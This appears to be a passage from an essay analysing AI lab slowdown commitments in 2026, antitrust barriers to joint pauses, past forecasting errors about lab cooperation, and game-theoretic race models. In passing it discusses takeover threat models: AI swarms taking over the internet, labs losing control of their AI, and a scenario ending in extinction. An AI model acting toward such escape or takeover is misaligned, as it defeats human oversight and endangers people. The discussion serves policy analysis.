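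The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he considered the matter closed.

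Three weeks earlier, it would have been surprising for these six companies to sign any joint safety document, and the part about outside evaluators resembles Amodei's first step. But none of them agreed to slow training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make its AI more independent, and *The New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The news from China was a little better. Around the time of the state visit that September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November. The hotline lets the two governments warn each other, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

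### The November plan and the six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for frontier labs and repeated his view that a general pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". The most original part was a waiting period. A lab that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later ones. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

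Amodei also announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said it could last longer if progress by January wasn't good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

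Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

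Hours later, Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared limits on AI. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin pointed out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

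| Date in 2026 | Event | Said, agreed or done |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Lab employees ask for tools to pace AI | Said |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses frontier training twice | Done by one lab |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman, Hassabis and Musk support it | Said |
| 15 September | OpenAI reveals weeks of safety work with Anthropic and Google | Done jointly, but the content is private |
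| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Agreed, with no slowdown |
| Autumn | Outside evaluators start work inside Anthropic | Done by one lab |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining and pauses general releases | Done by one lab |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait as an experiment | Promised by one lab |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits | Said |

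In each actual slowdown in the table, a company acted alone. The labs made one agreement together, but it does not include a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them when the run starts.

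The group estimated the effect of waiting periods too. Its first milestone was AI that fully automates AI research, and its second was AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every frontier model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait after every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

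A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, and each model would otherwise help to build the next. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require a deal with China. Lifland also thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious.

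Judging the delay by those two or three days is a little unfair, because Anthropic wanted time to make one model safer, and six weeks of security work may do that whether or not AI progress slows anywhere else. But Amodei had called in September for slower progress, and by that standard the delay achieved almost nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the 14-day wait more harshly. He had earlier compared the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. If Anthropic is six model generations away from dangerous superintelligence, waiting 14 days for each would add up to twelve weeks.

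### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Competition law gives the labs a reason to act separately. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat an agreement that does nothing but limit production much like an agreement to raise prices, since scarcity drives prices up. They normally condemn such deals without considering any benefits. The companies risk huge fines, their executives risk prison, and customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses. Yildirim reported that some legal experts think an industry-wide pause in AI development would be an illegal "output restriction" of this kind.

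A good motive doesn't solve the problem. In the 1970s an American society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Earlier, in 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back technology that reduced pollution. They settled without admitting guilt, but if the accusation was true, their agreement made the air dirtier.

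A lab that slows down alone breaks no competition law, even if it hopes others will follow. Labs are also allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them. They can usually share safety information, and Lehane pointed to airlines, which are allowed to exchange sensitive safety data. The Obama administration gave similar reassurance about sharing information on cyberattacks. The legal risk begins when competitors agree on how fast each will go. Even a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same might look like an invitation to collude.

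This may explain why Amodei and OpenAI disagreed about the law. Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, either through a standards body or by granting waivers. OpenAI's Lehane didn't expect to need a waiver. Both could be right, because the labs probably don't need special permission to exchange warnings but probably do to agree on limits to how fast they develop AI.

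The administration did not immediately offer help. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said he wouldn't prejudge the question before consulting colleagues. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Two senators had introduced a bill in July that would relax the rules for cooperation on AI security, but Congress had not passed it by the time the talks became public.

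Yildirim reported that some experts saw no reason to change the law, arguing that the labs' safety cooperation could fall under the Obama-era guidance on cyberattacks. This seems sensible for information-sharing, where the labs mainly need to know what is legally safe. It helps less with a joint limit on speed, because guidance only reflects how officials read the law. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and a judge can disagree with the officials.

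The legal risk makes the events of 2026 harder to interpret, because labs would make general statements and act alone whether they badly wanted to pause together or had no intention of doing so. But the law doesn't explain why the separate steps were so small, since Anthropic could have delayed its model by six months without asking anyone.

### Three readings of 2026

On one reading, the old forecast was right but early, and the order of events fits this well. The labs competed for years, their own models frightened them, and within about two months the heads of the leading American labs supported a slowdown. Amodei reversed his position in less than a year, citing the danger. A 2018 prediction that lab leaders would call for a joint slowdown once AI became visibly dangerous should be marked "came true". A prediction that they would slow down together is "not yet due" if it had no deadline.

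That second mark is a little too generous, because a prediction of this kind is very hard to refute. Whenever rivals fail to cooperate, a defender can say the danger wasn't plain enough yet. It wasn't plain to everybody in 2026. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, and Trump drew a very different conclusion from the year's incidents than Amodei did. A worse accident might persuade more people, but late-stage cooperation could then arrive as predicted and still be too late to help. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and he feared a swarm that could take over the internet by September 2027 at the latest.

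"Only talk" is a fair description of the joint slowdown, but not of everything the labs did separately. The accord has no penalties, OpenAI's proposal has no first limit, and the most concrete delay postponed dangerous capabilities by days. Still, some of the labs' steps required more sacrifice than talk usually does. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic gives up revenue while it holds back new models. Outside evaluators also now work inside Anthropic and can report what they find.

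The most suspicious reading is that a slowdown serves the companies already in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race. In a companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also objected to the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by government penalties. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the labs' plan "a cartel by another name."

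Self-interest surely plays some part. In the 2013 race model, a leader can take more safety precautions than a follower, and Anthropic's delay is what the model predicts for a company that thinks it is ahead. But self-interest doesn't explain some of the proposals well. A freeze would preserve the leader's position, but a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader most and give the others time to catch up. Altman and Musk also supported the slowdown, although their companies weren't leading. More than a thousand employees signed the July statement, and many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if their company slowed down and its rivals didn't.

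A slowdown could still be real if the motive were selfish. In Askell and colleagues' model, companies cooperate because it is in their interest, and the late-stage forecast was always that danger would make it so. Gomez and Karpf have a stronger point about who writes the rules. If the leading labs set the standards and choose their own inspectors, they could burden smaller competitors while changing little about how they build their most dangerous models.

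## The reasoning errors that recur

One of the few hopeful forecasts about AI cooperation came true in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American labs backed a slowdown. The table lists it with the other main claims about how labs and states would treat one another. Nobody between 2015 and 2018 worded the two late-stage claims quite like this, but anyone who expected cooperation near the end was counting on them.

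| Claim | Outlook | Kind | Mark at the end of 2026 | Where it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2015: a neutral lab will calm the race | Hopeful | Plan | False | The lab needed investors |
| Weapons letter, 2015: governments should ban autonomous weapons | Hopeful | Recommendation | No score | One state can block a consensus |
| Asilomar, 2017: teams should cooperate on safety | Hopeful | Recommendation | No score | Nobody had to follow it |
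| Rosa and colleagues, 2017: narrow AI is unlikely to start a winner-takes-all race | Hopeful | Prediction | Too vague to score | "Narrow" stopped fitting the AI that labs built |
| OpenAI, 2018: will assist a safe rival close to AGI | Hopeful | Promise | Too vague to score | Several labs drew level, and nobody could rule on the trigger |
| Late-stage cooperation: lab leaders will call for a slowdown | Hopeful | Conditional forecast | Came true | |
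| Late-stage cooperation: labs will slow down together | Hopeful | Conditional forecast | Not yet due | The labs have agreed on no limits |
| Dafoe, 2018: cooperation is likelier under six conditions | Mixed | Conditional forecast | Too vague to score | He set no thresholds |
| Altman, 2015: nobody will stop AI development | Gloomy | Prediction | Came true so far | |
| Crootof, 2015: states are unlikely to make and keep an effective weapons ban | Gloomy | Prediction | Not yet due, right so far | |
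| Rosa and colleagues, 2017: competitive pressure will grow | Gloomy | Prediction | Came true | |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017: race talk makes a dangerous race likelier | Gloomy | Conditional forecast | Too vague to score | Nobody can observe the world without the talk |
| OpenAI, 2018: will publish less | Gloomy | Prediction | Came true | |
| Hogarth, 2018: states will compete harder | Gloomy | Prediction | Came true | |
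| Hogarth, 2018: no antitrust action against Google or Amazon | Gloomy | Prediction | False | Fear of China didn't protect them |
| CNAS, 2018: many AI arms races, not an American–Chinese face-off | Gloomy | Prediction | Partly true | Few countries could afford the hardware |

Six reasoning errors could explain why the hopeful claims went wrong. People treated stated intentions as predictions. They assumed that no new competitors would appear. They ignored what investors want in return for their money. They planned for the last stage of the race and neglected the years before it. They relied on a trigger, but nobody was responsible for judging whether it had been met. And they inferred that rivals would cooperate because all of them would gain from it.

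### What people could have known

Errors are easy to find once you know how things turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing an outcome distorts people's judgment of how predictable it was. People also misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) therefore tried to judge five well-known predictions by what the predictors knew at the time.

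The Dartmouth summer project of 1956 gave artificial intelligence its name. When planning it, the four organisers thought ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They had grounds for this forecast, though it now looks absurd. They had built computers and founded information theory, they broke the problem into sensible parts, and computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted that the field's optimism would fade. He was closer to the truth, although anyone judging by credentials at the time would have sided with the computer scientists.

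So a forecast can fail without bad reasoning behind it. The same researchers also found that a forecaster's score depends on who assesses the predictions. They split the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to assess them. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify 11%. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

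Forecasts about cooperation are harder than most. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list of conditions under which experts tend to judge well, which includes assessing things rather than behaviour, repeating the same task, and getting quick feedback. A forecast that rival labs will cooperate near AGI concerns behaviour in a situation that has never occurred, and the forecaster may wait ten years for the answer, so we should expect low accuracy even from clever forecasters.

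Forecasts about the politics of AI still need a date and a test. The yearly State of AI Report has published predictions since 2018 and graded them in public, and it counts those about regulators and opposition to data centres among its best. It gave itself only partial credit for the data centre prediction because it had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results. This suggests that forecasters can score predictions about the politics of AI when they word the questions carefully.

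### Taking an intention for a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues treat a plan as a conditional prediction that it will achieve its aim if someone carries it out. Using a promise to predict what will happen also requires a forecast that its maker will still want to keep it when the time comes. People who read OpenAI's stop-competing clause in 2018 as evidence of how the race would end had to assume that OpenAI would still want to honor it.

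They had some reason to. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", and he may well have meant it. OpenAI likewise wrote in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, but the same sentence begins by saying that OpenAI would try to build AGI directly. Both intentions can be sincere, but readers can't tell from that which one OpenAI would follow if they conflicted.

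Company statements of this sort have not lasted long. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and finally dropped the word "safely" (Gioino 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Google kept its weapons pledge for less than seven years, and Anthropic kept its commitment to pause for less than two and a half. Nobody had these figures in 2018, but a careful reader could have noticed that OpenAI introduced the Charter as a strategy it had "refined over the past two years", which suggests that more changes would follow. Altman made this explicit in 2026, when he listed being prepared to update OpenAI's positions among its principles.

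OpenAI's statement that it would publish less is the counterexample, since it was also about the company's own future conduct and it came true. The difference is that secrecy helped OpenAI commercially. A reader of the Charter in 2018 could have asked how much OpenAI would have to give up to keep each commitment. The promise to step aside for a rival would have required by far the largest sacrifice, which made it the least reliable.

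### Newcomers

The stop-competing clause and the 2013 race model both leave out new entrants. People who had helped found or lead OpenAI later started at least four more labs, including Anthropic and xAI.

Extra competitors complicate negotiations and also give each lab more reason to race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), which compares AI governance with other failures to cooperate, cites a result from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on groups. If racing does a fixed amount of harm and everyone shares it, each racer bears less of it as the group grows. Suppose that racing earns a lab 10 and does 30 worth of harm, split evenly. With two labs, the racer bears 15 of the harm and is better off holding back, but with four it bears only 7.5 and is better off racing.

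A forecaster in 2018 could have expected new labs without any special insight, though not named them. OpenAI was less than three years old and had already shown that a few well-known researchers with rich backers could start a serious lab.

This error played no part in the weapons talks, where much the same states have met since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. CNAS made the opposite mistake and expected more countries to compete than could afford to.

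### What investors wanted

OpenAI did foresee that it would need money and that this need might change its focus. In its Charter, it said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus." It planned to license some of its technology instead (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*), but three years later it released ChatGPT.

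The need for capital then grew with success. After the 2023 crisis, a new board announced that OpenAI's mission would require far more capital, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025). The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* adds that selling shares to the public would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders. Dasdan thinks a firm that can't raise enough money for its computing risks becoming obsolete, and cites OpenAI's two restructurings as an example.

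Blaming the founders for not foreseeing how much money they would need would be unfair, because even Sutskever thought in early 2016 that ideas mattered more than large computer clusters. But the founders could have asked in 2015, without needing a view about how AI works, who would pay if the work turned out to cost billions, and what those funders would want.

Companies don't always do what investors want, though. In November 2026 Anthropic held back new models and gave up revenue while it was preparing to list its shares. And Google dropped its weapons pledge even though it didn't need outside funding.

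### The years before the last stage

In the stop-competing clause, OpenAI worried about "late-stage AGI development" turning into a race. Hassabis hoped that scientists would take the final steps to AGI together. Both placed the important decisions near the end and seemed to assume that the people making them would not be constrained by what had happened earlier.

The labs that reached 2026 were not free in that way. They owed money and had customers to keep, and several of their leaders had fallen out years earlier. The danger did change some minds. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced that September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". But by then OpenAI's commitments made slowing down very expensive.

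Of the six errors, this one was among the easiest to spot in 2018, because the evidence was in the Charter. A few lines below its promise to stop competing, OpenAI wrote that it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence. Together, the two passages describe a lab that would compete as hard as it could until the last couple of years before AGI and then stop. Readers could have asked at the time how years of competing would affect the lab's ability to stop.

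Some people did plan for the earlier years. Duettmann and colleagues wanted states to practise on easier agreements first. Hassabis himself said at Asilomar in 2017 that people should work on coordination straight away, so he can't have thought it would happen without effort.

Late-stage forecasts are also unusually easy to defend after they fail. The psychologist Philip Tetlock catalogued the excuses experts make for failed predictions. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three in its summary of his book: the timing was off, it was a close call, or the forecaster had bad luck. Someone who expected late-stage cooperation can say the timing was off and cite the merger talks of 2023 as a close call, but a forecast that allows both excuses in advance rules out very few outcomes.

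### Triggers without a judge

OpenAI's Charter included a promise that depended on AGI. OpenAI also had a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison traced how the wording of that contract changed.

In 2019 OpenAI said only that it would license "pre-AGI technologies". In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a strange definition of intelligence, but it is measurable. In October 2025 they added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

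OpenAI knew how to make a vague trigger usable, and did so when it was negotiating with a partner that had billions at stake. The Charter's promise stood to benefit some future rival, which could not negotiate because no one yet knew who it would be.

The contract also shows that a judge isn't enough to keep a trigger in place. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms, with payments that run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. Both parties preferred a fixed schedule to an argument about AGI, and nobody else had a right to object. A trigger therefore also needs someone who would lose from its removal and can prevent it.

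On the day the Charter was published, a forecaster could have asked who would decide whether its promise applied and seen that it named no one. OpenAI made a similar but looser promise in 2023, writing that "at some point" the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing AI could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes a reader who concluded that OpenAI was ready to stop releasing models if things went badly. The reader had inferred nearly all of that commitment, because OpenAI hadn't said what threshold would trigger the change, who would decide, or what it would do differently.

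### Expecting cooperation because everyone would gain

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes suggested that people might work fifteen hours a week within a century, since machines would produce so much more. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Dasdan argues that firms and workers might all prefer shorter hours, but that any firm which cuts them alone loses customers to the others. (Some economists reply that people simply preferred more income.)

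He applies the same reasoning to AI. Everyone may prefer a world in which all hold back to one in which all race, even though each party does better by racing whatever the others do. In that situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, showing people how much they would all gain from restraint won't make them hold back. The Asilomar principle and the hope for a neutral lab both relied on the shared gain without accounting for each party's incentive to race.

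A company isn't always tempted to race when its rivals hold back. In the made-up payoffs used earlier, joint cooperation earns a company 10 and racing alone earns it 8, so a company that trusts its rivals will hold back too. This is a trust dilemma, and Dasdan notes that some researchers think the race to superintelligence is one. If they are right, the optimists of 2017 were sensible to spend their time on meetings and trust, but they weren't if racing alone earns 12. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and lab leaders may disagree about them.

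Sometimes the shared gain doesn't exist either. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to hold in wartime, and Dasdan points out that a limit on drones may favour one side. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024. By one account, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. A drone that can finish the attack without a signal is therefore very valuable to whichever army gets it first. Armies that gave up chemical weapons could do most of the same things with conventional ones, and those that didn't give them up were shamed for breaking a taboo. Armies have no such substitute for AI, and leading in it brings prestige.

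The inference held for the agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from it, and neither had much reason to cheat. The labs' exchange of warnings about threats is similar.

A forecaster in 2015 could easily have known this. Robyn Dawes had set out the two conditions for such dilemmas in 1980, and the 2013 race model applied much the same reasoning to AI. Some of the people who hoped for cooperation had written or read that model, so ignorance of the theory can't fully explain their hope. They may have thought AGI was dangerous enough to change the payoffs.

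### Few cases, closely linked

There is less evidence for these six errors than their number suggests. The main example for four of them (the intention, the newcomers, the last stage and the missing judge) is OpenAI's stop-competing clause, which is one paragraph by one company. A critic could fairly say that OpenAI wrote a badly designed promise in 2018 and that we can conclude little else from it.

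Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing an explanation by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. If progress had depended on clever ideas and small computers, as Sutskever believed in early 2016, donors might have been able to fund OpenAI, and nobody would now list the neglect of capital as an error. That lesson depends on a fact about deep learning that few people knew. The lack of a judge, by contrast, would have caused trouble in almost any history in which a rival came close to AGI, and the assumption that shared gains are enough would have caused trouble wherever the private gain from racing was large.

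Opinions in this small community were also linked. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, recalled that a few years earlier many people around him had thought that the risk from AI was very high and that AGI would probably arrive soon and suddenly. He said these views had since softened. He felt that something had gone wrong with the reasoning, though he wasn't sure what. He suspected, among other things, that people had deferred too much to prominent figures and had failed to notice how uncertain those figures were. Others who had been there replied that they didn't remember such a shift, or that newcomers with different views accounted for much of it.

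Garfinkel admitted that he only hazily remembered what he had believed just three years earlier. Fischhoff described this problem, and it is why written forecasts are much more useful than recollections. Garfinkel also acknowledged that the newer, calmer views might be the mistaken ones. After the progress of 2025 and 2026, the people who had expected AGI soon look less foolish than they did in 2020.

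A forecaster's sense of having missed something obvious is weak evidence that it was obvious at the time. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes how its writer missed crucial developments in the pandemic and in AI, and felt each time that a little more effort would have revealed them. It acknowledges that this feeling may be hindsight bias. The same caution applies to every claim above that forecasters could have known something, though less to claims based on a document's own text.

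### Statements meant to persuade

A stronger objection is that many of these statements were meant to influence people rather than predict the future. The Asilomar signers wanted to make cooperation normal, and OpenAI wanted rivals to trust it. Scoring the statements as forecasts could therefore mean judging them by the wrong standard.

The cooperation game shows why such statements can be worth making even if they are too optimistic. With the earlier payoffs, hopeful declarations at a conference might raise a company's confidence that its rival will cooperate from 60% to 70%, above the 67% at which cooperating becomes the better choice. If the rival reasons in the same way, both companies cooperate, as the declarations said they would. By that standard, the Asilomar principles succeeded if they led labs to take more care than they otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what labs would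 have done without the principles, but the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic performed on each other's models in 2025 are at least the sort of thing the signers asked for.

This excuses many of the speakers, but it doesn't help their listeners. Whatever OpenAI hoped to achieve with the Charter, a donor, new employee or government official who relied on it had to estimate whether OpenAI would keep its word. Most of the six errors are mistakes by readers, or by writers who came to believe their own appeals.

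Anyone who discounts hopeful statements because of their purpose should discount gloomy ones too. When Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an AGI Manhattan Project, he was asking them for billions of dollars. Such warnings can also help to cause a race.

### Would pessimists have scored better?

In the table, the pessimists were right more often than the optimists. Of the eight gloomy claims, four came true, one was partly true and one was false. Of the seven hopeful claims, one came true, one was false and five have no verdict. But the comparison overstates the pessimists' advantage, because most of the hopeful claims were promises, plans or recommendations, whereas nearly all the gloomy ones were predictions.

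The gloomy predictions were also easier. Labs and states were already competing in 2018, so saying that they would go on competing was close to predicting no change, which is a surprisingly good rule. Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts for almost twenty years, and Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* explains that simple algorithms outperformed the experts. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* reports that even the better group of experts only barely beat "always predict no change". Good and bad forecasters differed in how they thought, not in whether they were optimists or pessimists, and those who organised everything around one big idea did worse.

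A tournament that began in 2022 produced a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicts no change. They overestimated progress in some green technologies and underestimated it in AI. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, but AI had reached that level by then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern in contests from 2021 and 2023, where experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did.

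People who worry about AI risk have done better on this. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, cites two whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate. The evidence for trusting such people about cooperation as well is weak. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that someone can be well calibrated on precise short-term questions and poorly calibrated on vague long-term ones.

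Pessimists also made mistakes, usually by drawing too strong a conclusion from a sound idea. Dreyfus recognized the weaknesses of early AI, but went on to suggest that digital computers might be near their limit. Hogarth correctly predicted that governments would become more nationalist about AI, and inferred from this that America would leave its big companies alone. Others expected a state-run race to AGI, which has not happened so far.

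A fairer test is to ask how a consistent pessimist would have done on questions that had no answer yet in 2018. Here are thirteen:

| Happened by December 2026 | Did not happen |
|---|---|
| Leading labs set up a joint safety body | Leading labs agree on a joint slowdown |
| Two leading labs test each other's models | A leading lab steps aside for a rival |
| Heads of leading labs call for a slowdown | States ban autonomous weapons |
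| America and China sign a declaration on AI risks | An international agency inspects labs |
| Their presidents agree on human control of nuclear weapons | America and China accept binding limits on AI |
| A binding treaty on AI opens for signature | States build advanced AI in a joint laboratory |
| The UN creates a scientific panel on AI | |

A pessimist who gave each of these a 10% chance would have a Brier score of 0.44, and an optimist who gave each a 90% chance would have 0.38. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

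Someone choosing the questions in 2026 can tilt the result, and a few more demanding ones would put the pessimist ahead, but the choice doesn't affect the pattern much. Everything on the left required little sacrifice from the parties, while everything on the right would have required them to give up something they badly wanted. A forecaster who gave 70% to the steps on the left and 10% to those on the right would have scored 0.05.

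That rule partly depends on hindsight, since it is easier to judge how much cooperation demands of people once you know what they did. But Dafoe described most of it in 2018. Two of his six conditions for cooperation were that a party loses little if the other side cheats, and that there is little to gain by cheating. Neither he nor anyone else at the time turned these conditions into probabilities for particular events.

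## What this implies for current governance forecasts

Forecasters can turn current claims into dated events with probabilities, which nobody did with Dafoe's conditions. Several of the best-known recent claims come from people who forecast professionally or build models of races. That is a better starting point than OpenAI's Charter had, but these people can still repeat the errors of 2017.

### Two scenarios from the same forecasters

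Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario AI 2027 in 2025. In it, the United States and China race while AI takes over AI research, and the story ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write AI 2027, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026.

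Most of the important events in AI 2027 are not yet due. The governance part will be hard to score even after their dates pass, because the scenario is also a warning. If the United States and China don't race, defenders can say the warning worked, and if they do, critics can say the scenario, which the vice president read, helped start the race.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the group avoids the most common error of 2017. Under the plan, America and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country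 secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The trigger is less precisely defined. In the scenario, several "Mythos moments" (named after the Anthropic model whose hacking skills caused alarm in April 2026) convince the American government that it is losing control, but the number required is unspecified. The Hugging Face attack looks like a Mythos moment, and the White House responded to that summer's events with a voluntary accord and a hotline.

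The planners published odds for Plan A. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening and put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the first figure covers only reaching the deal, the chance of reaching one that also lasts ten years without serious impairment is about 2–8%.

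Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He is right about the politics. A reader of the group's announcement added that in the plan, politicians adopt the safety community's view of AI by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that a frightened government might take over the companies. But a plan with a 5% chance can still be worth working for, and the details about inspecting data centres would be useful in a smaller deal. However, citing Plan A as evidence that such a deal is coming repeats the mistake that readers of the Charter made.

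### Whether self-interest could stop a race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute the common view that a moratorium is impossible because each country does better by racing. They model two states that each either race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms each state by an amount C. The model allows this disaster to be worse than losing, unlike the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

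Racing makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is low, a small advantage nearly decides the race. The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds. Above the lower one, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause, and above the higher one, each prefers to pause even if its rival races. The table shows the thresholds for two equal states unless otherwise noted.

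| Assumptions | Joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is better whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Lower risk from racing (5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| One state ahead by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Between the two thresholds, both racing and pausing are stable, and the outcome depends on trust. In the first row, this range covers any disaster that is 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The last row shows a problem for a moratorium between a leader and a follower. If C is 2, the leader prefers to pause, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

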